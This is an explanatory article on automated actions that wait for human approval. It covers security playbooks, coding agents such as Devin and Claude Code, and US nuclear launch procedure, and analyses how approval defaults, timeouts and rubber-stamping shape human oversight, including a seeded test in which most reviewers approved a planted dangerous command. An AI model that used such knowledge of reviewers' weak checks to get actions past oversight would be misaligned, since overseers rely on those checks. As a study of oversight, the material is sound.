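# Prepared Actions Awaiting One-Click Human Release: Time Saved and Judgment Kept

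## What a prepared action with a human release is

A prepared action with a human release is a response that software has fully prepared but will not carry out until a person authorizes it. Militaries, network-security teams, hospitals and software companies all use this arrangement, largely to get close to the speed of automation while leaving the decision to a person. *Pre-staging* means preparing an action, aiming it at a target and queueing it before anyone has authorized it. The *release* is the human act that lets the action go ahead. A *one-click release* takes a single simple step, such as pressing Approve.

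Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide to the company's network-security software, includes an example workflow for dealing with an infected office computer. When an alert about a machine comes in, the software opens a case file, searches the logs for entries about that machine and sends them to a language model. The model classifies the event as a confirmed compromise, likely benign or needing review, and adds a rationale. The workflow then pauses and shows an analyst the machine's name, the model's classification and rationale, and the question "Isolate this host?", with a control to approve or reject. If the analyst approves, the software sends a ready-made request to the program that can cut the machine off from the network. If the analyst rejects, it records "no action" in the case file. Elastic recommends this kind of pause before steps that can themselves do damage, such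 as deleting data, blocking a user or isolating a machine, which keeps an infection from spreading but also keeps the machine from doing its job.

### Five stages of delay

The time such a response takes, from the first sign of trouble to the finished action, splits into five stages:

- D, detection: software or a person notices that something calls for a response.
- P, preparation: someone or something gathers the evidence, picks a response and fills in its target.
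- N, reaching the approver: the request travels to a person with the authority to say yes, who may be asleep or in a meeting.
- R, review: that person reads, thinks and decides.
- X, transmission and execution: the order goes out and takes effect.

The total is then

T = D + P + N + R + X

The sum is exact only if each stage waits for the previous one to finish. If the software pages the analyst while it is still searching the logs, N and P overlap, and the total time is less than the sum.

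*Authorization latency* is P + N + R, the middle terms of the sum. It runs from when a situation calls for a response until a person with authority approves one. Pre-staging mainly shortens P. In the example above, an engineer wrote the isolation request well before the alert arrived, so P includes only a log search and a call to a language model. Preparation doesn't shorten N, because an analyst who is asleep won't see the request any sooner. In one version of Elastic's software, a request for approval stays open for 24 hours by default, which suggests that the company expects some of its customers to be slow to answer. How much of T preparation saves therefore depends on which term was large to begin with.

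The effect on R is harder to interpret. Review gets faster with no loss when a good summary spares the analyst a search through the logs, but it also gets faster when the analyst stops reading the summary. Timing the review doesn't distinguish these cases, which causes much of the difficulty with prepared actions.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, divide the process differently. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A prepared action automates most or all of them but requires human approval before the last. The reviewer judges a choice that software has already made and may never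 see the alternatives discarded earlier. Elastic's analyst can isolate the machine or leave it alone, but the form has no option to lock a single user's account, which might be the better response.

### Consent, veto and authority granted in advance

Under *consent*, the machine may not act until a person approves. Under *veto*, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Under authority granted in advance, the machine acts within rules a person has already set, without asking about each case.

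*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out the ten levels of automation usually used to describe such differences. In the version later writers usually give, the person makes the decision at levels 1 to 4, while the computer offers nothing at level 1, a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and one recommendation at level 4. At level 5, which is consent, the computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6, which is veto, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. At levels 7 to 10 it acts on its own, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards.

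They are next to each other on the scale, but doing nothing has opposite results under the two. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, offers both. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In its automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, according to Cummings and colleagues, and crews typically left the system in that mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a battery whose radar had targeted him. Cummings and colleagues report a belief that the automatic mode was at fault. Batteries close to one another produced false targets on the operators' screens, and 15 seconds was too short to rule those out and check through another channel whether an aircraft was friendly. The operator was already at the console,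 so N was close to zero, but R needed more time than the system allowed.

Let w be the time that a system waits for an answer. If N + R is longer than w, a consent system does nothing, while a veto system acts. If this happens routinely, the veto system behaves as it would with nobody there.

A timeout can turn consent into veto while the screen stays the same. Devin, a coding agent (a program that plans and writes software on a user's behalf), shows the user a plan before it starts work. According to *Interactive Planning*, the guide to this feature from Devin's maker, Cognition, Devin by default waits thirty seconds for feedback and then proceeds, even if the user is away from the screen. Clicking "Wait for my approval" makes Devin wait for an answer, which moves the arrangement from level 6 back to level 5. In Elastic's workflow, by contrast, if nobody responds before the timeout, the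 step fails or the software cancels the run, and the suspect machine stays on the network.

If no one responds, a system can either hold the prepared action or carry it out, and neither default is always safe. Holding a request to isolate a computer may leave an intruder active for a day, whereas going ahead with a plan to edit code usually risks only edits that the user can discard. The choice should depend on whether a wrong action or a missed one would do more harm.

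An agent given authority in advance needs no release. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) explain this difference from one-click release using five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4, in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks might describe their AI agents. At T2 a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. Their example is a loan agent that checks credit and income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems. At T4 people make their decision earlier, when they write the rules, and nobody approves individual actions. For example, a card-fraud model accepts or declines a payment within milliseconds under those rules, and a person hears about it later.

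Sheridan and Verplank's scale handles this case badly because it doesn't measure how tightly a person has limited the model. For the single payment, the fraud model sits at level 7 or above, but so would a model with no rules. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The levels are still useful for distinguishing consent from veto.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Level | Example |
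|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No action | 5 | Elastic's isolation request; Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Veto | Action after a set time | 6 | Devin's default; Patriot in automatic mode |
| Authority granted in advance | The question does not arise | 7 or above | Card-fraud model at tier T4 |

Systems also move between the rows. Elastic suggests that a new workflow might ask for approval of each action in its first few runs, then switch to full automation "once trusted". Claude Code, a coding agent that used to ask users to approve commands one at a time, made a similar move in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier now checks each action for most individual and team subscribers, allowing the safe ones and blocking the risky ones. Changing the default was enough to move these users from consent to authority granted in advance.

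### Approval rates and catch rates

Consent can also weaken with no change of settings. *Rubber-stamping* is approving without enough scrutiny to notice an action that should be refused. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study of AI agents and the people who review them, describes the standard case. A reviewer who has approved some three hundred harmless requests is tired and ready to press Approve again, and approves a malicious request along with the rest. If that happens, the arrangement is nominally level 5 but closer to level 7 in practice. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme for banks, a bank's claim about an agent's autonomy tier likewise fails if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance.

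Reflexive acceptance is harder to recognize in a log. A very high approval rate does not necessarily mean that people are approving reflexively, because most of the proposals may have deserved approval.

The approval rate of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on US government requests for surveillance, is misleading. Press reports often cited the rate, which was more than 99%, as a sign that the court approved applications without scrutiny. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, answered in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the figure covered only final applications. The government normally had to submit a draft at least seven days ahead, the court's lawyers reviewed it, and the government often amended or withdrew an application after learning that a judge would not approve it. Between July and September 2013, the court's inquiries or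 actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. Walton conceded that deciding what counted as a substantive change, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a judgment call, and he was defending his own institution. The 24.4% figure is good evidence that someone was reading the applications, but it is not evidence of whether the judges stopped the ones they should have.

A little algebra makes the general point. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, c the share of bad proposals that the reviewer refuses, and f the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then

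share refused = bc + (1 − b)f

If one proposal in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer (c = 1, f = 0) approves 99% of proposals, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything without looking.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. It takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone is not enough to show reflexive clicking, because perfect reviewers would also approve 97% of commands if 3% were bad. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude Code proposes adds little support. It shows that users are willing to say no, but people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as danger.

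A log of mostly sound proposals holds little evidence about rubber-stamping, which concerns what a reviewer would do with a bad one. A *seeded test* places a known bad proposal among ordinary ones to see whether the reviewer refuses it. The *catch rate* is the share of bad proposals that reviewers refuse or correct, which is c in the formula if a correction counts as a refusal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such planted errors canaries. They regard a missed canary as direct evidence that a reviewer's judgment has slipped, and shrinking review times and falling rates of disagreement as only suggestive.

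Anthropic ran a test of this kind. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, which is far stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97% approval rate among ordinary users. If ordinary users caught bad commands at the testers' rate and refused nothing else, about 22% of all commands would have to be bad to account for their refusals, which is hard to believe of routine coding. Most of those refusals were probably of harmless commands that the user didn't want.

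There are reasons to be cautious about the 13.6% figure. Anthropic published it in support of a product change that removed human approvals. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake, which probably made them less careful than usual, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show whether a minority read every request or everyone read about one in seven. A manager would want to know which, because the two problems call for different remedies.

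A catch rate also needs to be reported with the false-refusal rate, f, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every bad proposal but is useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, uses the standard tool for this, signal detection theory. It separates sensitivity (how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound) from the criterion (how much evidence of a fault the overseer wants before rejecting). Two analysts might each catch 80% of bad isolation requests, while one refuses 5% of the good requests and the other refuses 60%. The second has little ability to tell the requests apart and a strong habit of refusing, and leaves many infected machines on the network.

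Test results also depend on how often the tester plants a bad proposal. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where errors are costly, human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of targets when the targets are rare, and targets become rarer as the machine improves. A test that plants one bad proposal in every ten may therefore overstate the performance of a reviewer who meets one in ten thousand at work. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether tests of complacency predict how people handle unusual cases in real operations.

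Each use of a prepared action, from a nuclear strike option to a line of code, raises two questions. The first is which part of the delay the preparation removed. The second is what the person releasing the action could still notice and refuse, given the time and information that remained. A seeded test is the best way to answer the second question. Where nobody has run one, the answer has to rest on weaker evidence about what was on the screen, how long the reviewer had, and whether anyone ever refused.

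## Nuclear strike options prepared before a crisis

The American system for launching nuclear weapons is the oldest large system of prepared actions awaiting a human release. The United States has kept strike options ready since 1960. Only the president may order their use, and nobody else has to agree. Officers, analysts and lawyers do most of the preparation, spending years choosing targets and writing plans, while machines mainly watch for enemy missiles and transmit orders.

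Planners built the system around the fear of a large Soviet surprise attack. America's land-based intercontinental missiles stand in fixed silos, so an enemy that struck first might destroy them before they could be launched. *Launch under attack* means firing the missiles after detecting an enemy launch but before the enemy's warheads arrive. Planners added this option to the war plan on 1 October 1979, according to records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents.

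### From presidential guidance to the Black Book

Preparation begins with a document in which the president sets out what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. Knight-Boyle describes the next steps in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists study that draws on interviews with former officials. The Secretary of Defense turns the president's guidance into priorities and force levels. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, turns those into instructions for the planners at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces.

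The planners decide which of an adversary's sites the United States would have to strike to meet the president's objectives. They then match a weapon to each target, weighing the weapon's explosive yield, range and accuracy against the target's size and hardness. Throughout the process, lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict, which requires that a strike be necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians and do no disproportionate harm. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense and their staffs help approve the options and brief the president.

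The finished options go into the "Black Book", which stays near the president at all times. STRATCOM keeps revising them. "That machine is turning all the time," Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle. If Russia dismantles missile silos under a treaty, planners remove them from the target list, and if it builds new ones, planners may add those.

Preparing nuclear strike options before a crisis goes further than the prepared isolation request in Elastic's security software, because much of the judgment is done in advance as well as the labour. A lawyer who finds a strike proportionate at the planning stage relies on an assumed scenario, so in a real war somebody has to check within minutes whether the facts still match it.

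### From a warning to a launch

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket almost as soon as it lifts off. Ground stations pass the data to STRATCOM, the Pentagon's command center and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Analysts there judge whether the attack is real. They look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official name of this rule as "dual phenomenology".

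If the warning holds up, officers convene a conference by secure phone or video. Normally they bring in increasingly senior people and add the president last, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president at once. The first conference is about what is happening. When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge at the Pentagon's command center opens a second, formal conference, where the STRATCOM commander would probably explain the choices. Some advisers may be out of reach, and the president is free to ignore the advice of those who take part.

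A military aide carries the Black Book and communications equipment in a briefcase, the "football", wherever the president goes. To give an order, the president chooses an option and proves his identity to the command center with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". This code doesn't unlock any weapons. The center then encrypts the order, which could take as little as a minute. The resulting message is about 150 characters long and contains the number of the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles.

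Launch crews compare the codes with a sealed card from a safe. Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 silo-based missiles. They enter the plan number into their computers to aim the missiles, then turn their keys at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch the squadron, so the other six officers could refuse without stopping the launch. Silo-based missiles can fire about two minutes after the crews receive the order. Submarines need about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle and 12 according to Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, a brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organization. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

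Few of the many people who must carry out a launch can judge whether it should happen. A crew in an underground bunker can tell that an order is genuine, but it has almost no way to tell whether the order is lawful or whether an attack is really under way. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command center and the STRATCOM commander would know enough to object. Requiring two people to act is therefore good protection against a rogue officer but does little to stop a mistaken president.

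How much those senior officers could do depends on whether the president started the conversation. If a president called out of the blue to order a strike, they would have time to ask why, and Kehler says he would have done so. If missiles were already on the way, the same questions would use up minutes the president needs.

### What fits into thirty minutes

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. To launch its silo-based missiles before the warheads hit them, the United States must get through all five stages of delay, D + P + N + R + X, faster than that. Options prepared in advance cut P to almost nothing. Some operational details are secret, so the timeline below combines published figures.

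| Minutes after the enemy launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles lift off and satellites detect them almost at once |
| First few minutes | Analysts assess the warning; officers may call the president |
| About 10 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 23 | Briefing, decision and identity check |
| 23 | Last order that gets American missiles to high altitude before impact |
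| 27 | Last order that gets them out of their silos |
| 30 | Warheads arrive |

The 23-minute row uses a 1975 RAND Corporation estimate, published by the National Security Archive, that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Altitude matters because an enemy could explode warheads above the silos to keep missiles from escaping. The 27-minute row allows one minute for the message and two for the crews, with no margin.

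By this arithmetic, about 13 minutes separate the radar confirmation from the last reasonably safe order. The president gets only part of that, since officers also have to explain the attack and describe the options. Published estimates of the president's share vary widely:

- Less than 10 minutes. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate briefing on launch authority, attributes this figure to "some analysts". It assumes a 30-minute flight and a launch before the attack damages American weapons or the command system, and it subtracts the mechanical and administrative steps. The minutes that remain cover absorbing the information, reviewing the options and deciding. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, gave a similar figure of at most 10 minutes in The Japan Times (2017).
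- Two to three minutes "at best". Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, an NTI timeline, starts from the same 30 minutes. He subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way, including the check for a false alarm, and the time needed to launch before impact. He counts only the time left to weigh options and consider alternatives.
- At most 12 minutes. Brown and Lewis quote this from a 2012 report by Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

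Lewis's name is on both the lowest and the highest estimates, which suggests that much of the difference comes from what each one counts. The lower figure better measures deliberation, because a president who spends six of ten minutes hearing what has happened has four left to think about it.

Even the time needed to carry out an order has been disputed. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, once allowed 11 minutes for launch crews to do their part and another four to decode and send messages. Blair, who served in a launch crew in the early 1970s, says the crews needed three minutes at most. If the company had been right, the president would have had almost no time to decide.

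Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time. If the seven-minute figure holds, an order would then have to come within about eight minutes of the enemy launch to be useful. A Pentagon study in 1981 considered a worse case, in which such missiles hit the command system first. These strikes would come only 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface, and the study found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time. Having options ready did not help, because the other stages alone took too long.

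These deadlines apply to missiles in silos and to the command system. Submarines take several times as long to fire, but an enemy can't reliably find them at sea, so their crews could wait for hours or days. Bombers can take off on warning and turn back later. Silo missiles put the president under the most time pressure because, although they are the fastest to fire, they are also the easiest to hit.

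### What the menu leaves out

Instead of choosing an option from the Black Book, the president can do nothing or ask STRATCOM for a new option, which officials call adaptive planning. According to Knight-Boyle's interviewees, planners can build a strike with a few weapons relatively quickly. They would not have time in a crisis to build one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives, partly because lawyers and planners in three offices would still have to review it.

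In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study the Pentagon commissioned at Congress's request, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) expect a president with only minutes to decide to rely on preplanned options. With more time, planners would adapt an option to the situation. A short deadline therefore makes a president more dependent on the preplanned options and less able to notice flaws in them.

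In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, pointed out serious flaws in the new launch-under-attack option. He wrote that it aimed at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets, and that nobody had thought much about why. He also warned that if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the warheads in the second. Odom wanted the option withdrawn, but his memorandum probably never went further than his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. A president with only a few minutes to decide probably could not have found these flaws himself, so somebody had to catch them during preparation. Odom is the only person known to have done so, and he was overruled or ignored.

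Jimmy Carter complained that the Black Book of strike options was too dense for a quick decision, so officials reduced it to a simpler list, which a military aide to Bill Clinton later compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. A short list is much easier to use in ten minutes, but it also gives the president fewer details to object to.

Advisers could make up for some of this if they knew the plans well. Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 current and former officials and other experts, found that most of the people likely to advise a president had little experience of the process. They did see progress in the conferences, where officers had rewritten the scripts to be more conversational and less like an interrogation, and had begun to practise for scenarios besides an all-out attack. They recommended that the procedure never be set up to push a president into deciding.

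Preparation can also make leaders more likely to go ahead with a plan, even when they have plenty of time to decide. In April 1945, more than three months before the first atomic bomb was dropped on Japan, the new president, Harry Truman, read a memorandum on the bomb by General Leslie Groves, who led the project to build it. Groves took for granted that the United States would use the bomb, and wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". In July he drafted the order to drop it, and the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved it. Truman did not start this process, and some historians conclude that he inherited the decision more than he made it. Knight-Boyle points out that he could still have stopped it.

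### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had loaded a training tape simulating an attack, and the system spread the data widely through the nuclear command network. The National Security Archive, citing declassified records, blames the routine testing of an overworked computer. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an emergency command plane took off (Kimball 2019). The alarm was stopped because officers at the warning center checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and because relations with Moscow were calm enough that people doubted the report from the start.

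The tape was rather like an unplanned seeded test. It showed a realistic false attack to officers who didn't know it was false, and they caught it. But this happened at a quiet moment. In a crisis, they might have lacked the doubt that helped them, and would then have had to depend on the radars.

In the cruder alarm of 3 June 1980, screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records. Kimball puts the number at 2,200, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research site that reconstructed the June alarms from the original documents, notes that accounts of them differ. Bomber crews began to man their aircraft, and missile crews are believed to have received launch warnings. Operators could tell from the erratic numbers that something was wrong with the equipment. The cause was a faulty computer chip. UPI (2019)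 counts three false alarms that May and June, and adds "faulty message design" as a cause.

In the best-known story from these alarms, which is also the least certain, an aide is said to have woken Brzezinski in the night to report an attack, then withdrawn the report just before Brzezinski was to telephone Carter. The National Security Archive's account dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. Odom's notes from the time raise doubts about whether it happened.

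The two alarms called for different safeguards. Anyone watching the screen could see that counts of 2, 0 and 200 made no sense. The training tape showed a coherent attack, so the surest way to expose it as false was to check a sensor that didn't depend on the same computer.

The Soviet Union and Russia have had similar scares. In 1983 Soviet satellites signaled the launch of several American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false. In January 1995 Russian warning crews reportedly mistook a Norwegian-American research rocket for an attack, and aides brought the nuclear command suitcase to Boris Yeltsin.

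Chambers and colleagues are reassured that Americans identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. This reflects well on the warning officers, but four successes is a small sample. If officers had only a 47% chance of recognizing each alarm as false, they would still get four in a row right about one time in twenty. Lesser false alerts that they handled correctly would strengthen the record. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, said after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency in handling them. No American president has had to decide whether to launch in response to a false warning, so the record doesn't show how well one would do.

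### The argument over prompt launch

Critics of launch under attack argue that it gives the president only a few minutes to check a warning that may be wrong before launching a weapon that nobody can call back. If he had no way to launch so quickly, he would have to wait, and more accurate information would have time to arrive. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, and Tom Collina, quoted by Knight-Boyle, argue that current policy pushes the president towards launching because missiles left in their silos may be destroyed. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but concluded that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

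Defenders such as Chambers and colleagues reply that the president can always wait, gather information or respond in some way other than launching. If an enemy aimed at only a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would survive, along with the submarines. The pressure to launch would become severe only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They worry more about a president who misreads an enemy's intentions during an actual war and orders a strike that makes things worse. They also count the opposite error, comparable to a reviewer refusing a sound proposal, in which a president waits too long and the enemy strikes again.

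The defence also rests on deterrence, because a Russian planner who knows that American missiles might leave their silos in time can't count on destroying them. Ronald Reagan made this ambiguity official in a 1981 directive, which stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but should leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond.

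These two replies are hard to combine. The option is supposed to deter an attack because a president might use it within minutes, and to be safe because he probably wouldn't. Both can be true, since even a small chance of a launch may discourage an attacker, but critics point out that the same chance exists when the warning is false. The disagreement is about whether a frightened president, with advisers on the line and a deadline approaching, would use his freedom to wait. His legal right to refuse is weak evidence that he would, since the Claude Code users who approved a dangerous command were also free to refuse.

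Some critics have proposed making the missiles slower to launch by pinning open safety switches, covering silos with earth or storing warheads separately. But in a crisis, each side might race to make its missiles ready again, and one might attack before the other finished. The Obama administration decided against lowering alert levels in 2010 partly for this reason. George W. Bush and Barack Obama had both criticized the high alert status of American missiles as candidates, but neither ended it in office.

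Brown and Lewis would leave some weapons on alert but have the president tell planners to assume that forces might wait days before retaliating, and to practise building new options for the situation at hand. This seems the more promising approach because a president who wanted time wouldn't have to depart from the plan to get it. It would give up some of the uncertainty that Reagan wanted, but the submarines could still retaliate. The Obama administration took a small step in this direction in 2013, when it told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. Chambers and colleagues would keep the prompt options and focus on better-prepared advisers, earlier warning and forces that can survive an attack.

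### Human control and the use of AI

From 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower gave US commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without a further presidential order, because warning was poor and orders travelled slowly. For some years, standing orders codenamed Furtherance also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them had attacked. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing these orders, and he agreed. The last formal grant of advance authority appears to have ended in 1992. Kehler attributed the retreat to a growing recognition that "the risks outweighed the benefits", though better communications also made it easier. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system in which special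 missiles would broadcast the launch order to surviving forces after an attack.

Current American policy keeps a person in the process. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires "positive human actions". The Congressional Research Service's summary of January 2026 still gives these as the policy and lists no newer rule.

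In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026) point out in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that no law requires the nuclear powers to do so.

AI could still have a role in warning and planning. General Anthony Cotton, while in charge of STRATCOM, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human in the loop. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading work on a tool to show a president critical information during a crisis. AI might also help planners build new options faster, which would reduce reliance on the prepared ones, but lawyers would still need time to review them.

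The 2022 promise also covers the warning that leads to a decision, because that warning is part of "informing" it. But the promise sets no standard for how careful the human review must be, so an analyst who accepted a machine's assessment after a two-second glance would arguably satisfy it.

Cortino and Murphy warn that an adversary could also use AI to disrupt sensor data or orders and cause confusion. A skilled attacker would presumably avoid readings as odd as 2, 0 and 200 missiles and try to fake a warning as convincing as the 1979 training tape. If satellites and radars fed the same AI summary, an analyst who saw only the summary could not check the sensor data directly, which is how the tape was exposed.

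## Security playbooks that wait for an analyst's approval

Companies and government agencies use the same arrangement to defend their computer networks, on a much smaller scale and far more often. A *security operations center* (SOC) is the team that watches a network for intruders. Monitoring software collects logs from the organization's machines and raises an alert when something looks unusual. *Security orchestration, automation and response* (SOAR) software then acts on the alert by running a *playbook*, a stored sequence of steps for that kind of event. A playbook might look up a suspicious address, open a case file, lock an account or cut a computer off from the network. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's national cyber-security center (ASD's ACSC), describes a playbook as a combination of plans for responding to an incident and keeping the business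 running. These two aims can conflict, which is the main reason some steps wait for a person.

### From alert to isolation

*Human-in-the-Loop Response Automation*, a tutorial by the security company LimaCharlie for its customers, deals with credential dumping, in which an intruder copies login details from a computer's memory and uses them to enter other machines. The playbook starts when a program with a name such as mimikatz.exe, a well-known credential-dumping tool, begins running. LimaCharlie concedes that matching on a file name is crude. A real rule would also check the command that started the program.

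Many playbooks then gather evidence. According to *How automation brings value to your security teams* (HeikeRitter, 2019), a post on Microsoft's security blog, Microsoft's software looks up who created a suspicious file, where it came from, whether it has a digital signature and which other machines have a copy. It then uses the answers to search further. If a particular process created the file, for instance, the software checks what else that process created and which addresses it contacted. An analyst would otherwise run these searches by hand, so this step accounts for much of the preparation time, P, that a playbook saves.

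The proposed next step is to isolate the computer from the network, as in Elastic's workflow. LimaCharlie's software posts a message in the team's chat channel with the names of the computer and the program, the question "Isolate this host?" and buttons to approve or deny.

In Google's SOAR product, the same step would go into a queue. According to Google Cloud's *Assign actions and playbook blocks*, a playbook runs until it reaches a step that its author marked as manual. The step then appears under "Pending Actions" on the case page and in the responsible analyst's work list, with a message from the author and sometimes a countdown. The analyst can execute or skip the step.

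If the analyst approves, LimaCharlie's playbook isolates the computer and records who approved. If the analyst denies the request, the computer stays connected, and the playbook tags it for closer monitoring for 24 hours.

LimaCharlie's reasons for asking a person are that an administrator may be running a legitimate tool on a server, or the company may have hired testers to attack its own network. An analyst who knows about the test can refuse the action at a glance, but one who doesn't has only a computer's name and a file name to go on. The approval step is most useful when the analyst has information about the business that the software lacks. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from interviews with 25 people who work in SOCs. A language model at one company kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted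 transfers in the middle of the night look just like data theft.

It also matters who can approve an action. When a request in Splunk's SOAR product goes to a group, the first member to approve it starts the playbook, according to Splunk's *Require user input using the Prompt block*. A playbook can also send a link to people outside the security team, who may be able to answer without logging in. Splunk warns against using these links for sensitive actions like quarantining a computer, presumably because anyone who had the link could approve the action.

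### When nobody answers

If an approval request arrives when nobody is at work, the result depends on the product and often on a setting that the playbook's author chose long before.

In most products, the action doesn't happen if nobody replies before the deadline. Palo Alto Networks' *Playbook Task Fields*, which covers version 6 of the company's SOAR product, describes a checkbox that makes the software answer the question itself when the deadline passes, using a yes or no that the playbook's author picked in advance. If the author picked yes for "Isolate this host?", the host is isolated unless an analyst says no in time. The thirty-second timer in the coding agent Devin works in much the same way. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects companies' computers, has the longest wait. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*,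 an action that needs approval stays in the queue for seven days.

| Product | How long it waits | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| LimaCharlie (tutorial) | 10 minutes | Counts as a denial; the computer stays connected but tagged |
| Google Cloud | Set by the author | The step fails; the playbook stops, moves on or takes another path |
| Splunk | Set by the author | The request closes and nobody can answer it |
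| Palo Alto Networks | Set by the author | An automatic yes or no, if the author chose one |
| Microsoft Defender | 7 days | Counts as a rejection |

Treating an unanswered request as a refusal makes the logs harder to read. LimaCharlie's sample code records an expired request with "denied" as its reason, and the only sign that nobody decided is the responder's name, "timeout". An auditor who counted denials without checking that field would mistake timeouts for analysts' refusals.

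Limiting approval requests can also backfire. LimaCharlie's playbook sends at most one request per computer per hour, so that a program that keeps restarting doesn't flood the chat channel. But the request expires after ten minutes. If everyone misses it, the same tool can run again on that computer for the next fifty minutes without triggering another request, although the software still reports each detection. LimaCharlie suggests sending managers a second request with a shorter deadline, then isolating the computer automatically if they don't answer either. The approval step would then work as a veto, because the isolation would go ahead if both groups failed to answer.

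### How Microsoft Defender changed its default

Microsoft switched many customers at once from approving actions to having them run automatically, and it explained why. The company announced automated investigations for Defender in 2018. An alert started an investigation, and the software classified each piece of evidence as malicious, suspicious or clean. For anything malicious, it prepared a *remediation*, such as quarantining a file or stopping a service.

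At first the default was to require approval for every remediation, but by May 2020 Microsoft was steering customers away from it. Riggs (2020), in *Automate the boring for your SOC with automatic investigation and remediation!*, ranked the settings from "Basic" for the default to "Best" for full automation. Two settings in between required approval only for files in certain folders. One of them let the software remove files from most folders automatically but required approval before removing any from the folders that hold Windows and installed programs, where a wrong removal is more likely to break the computer.

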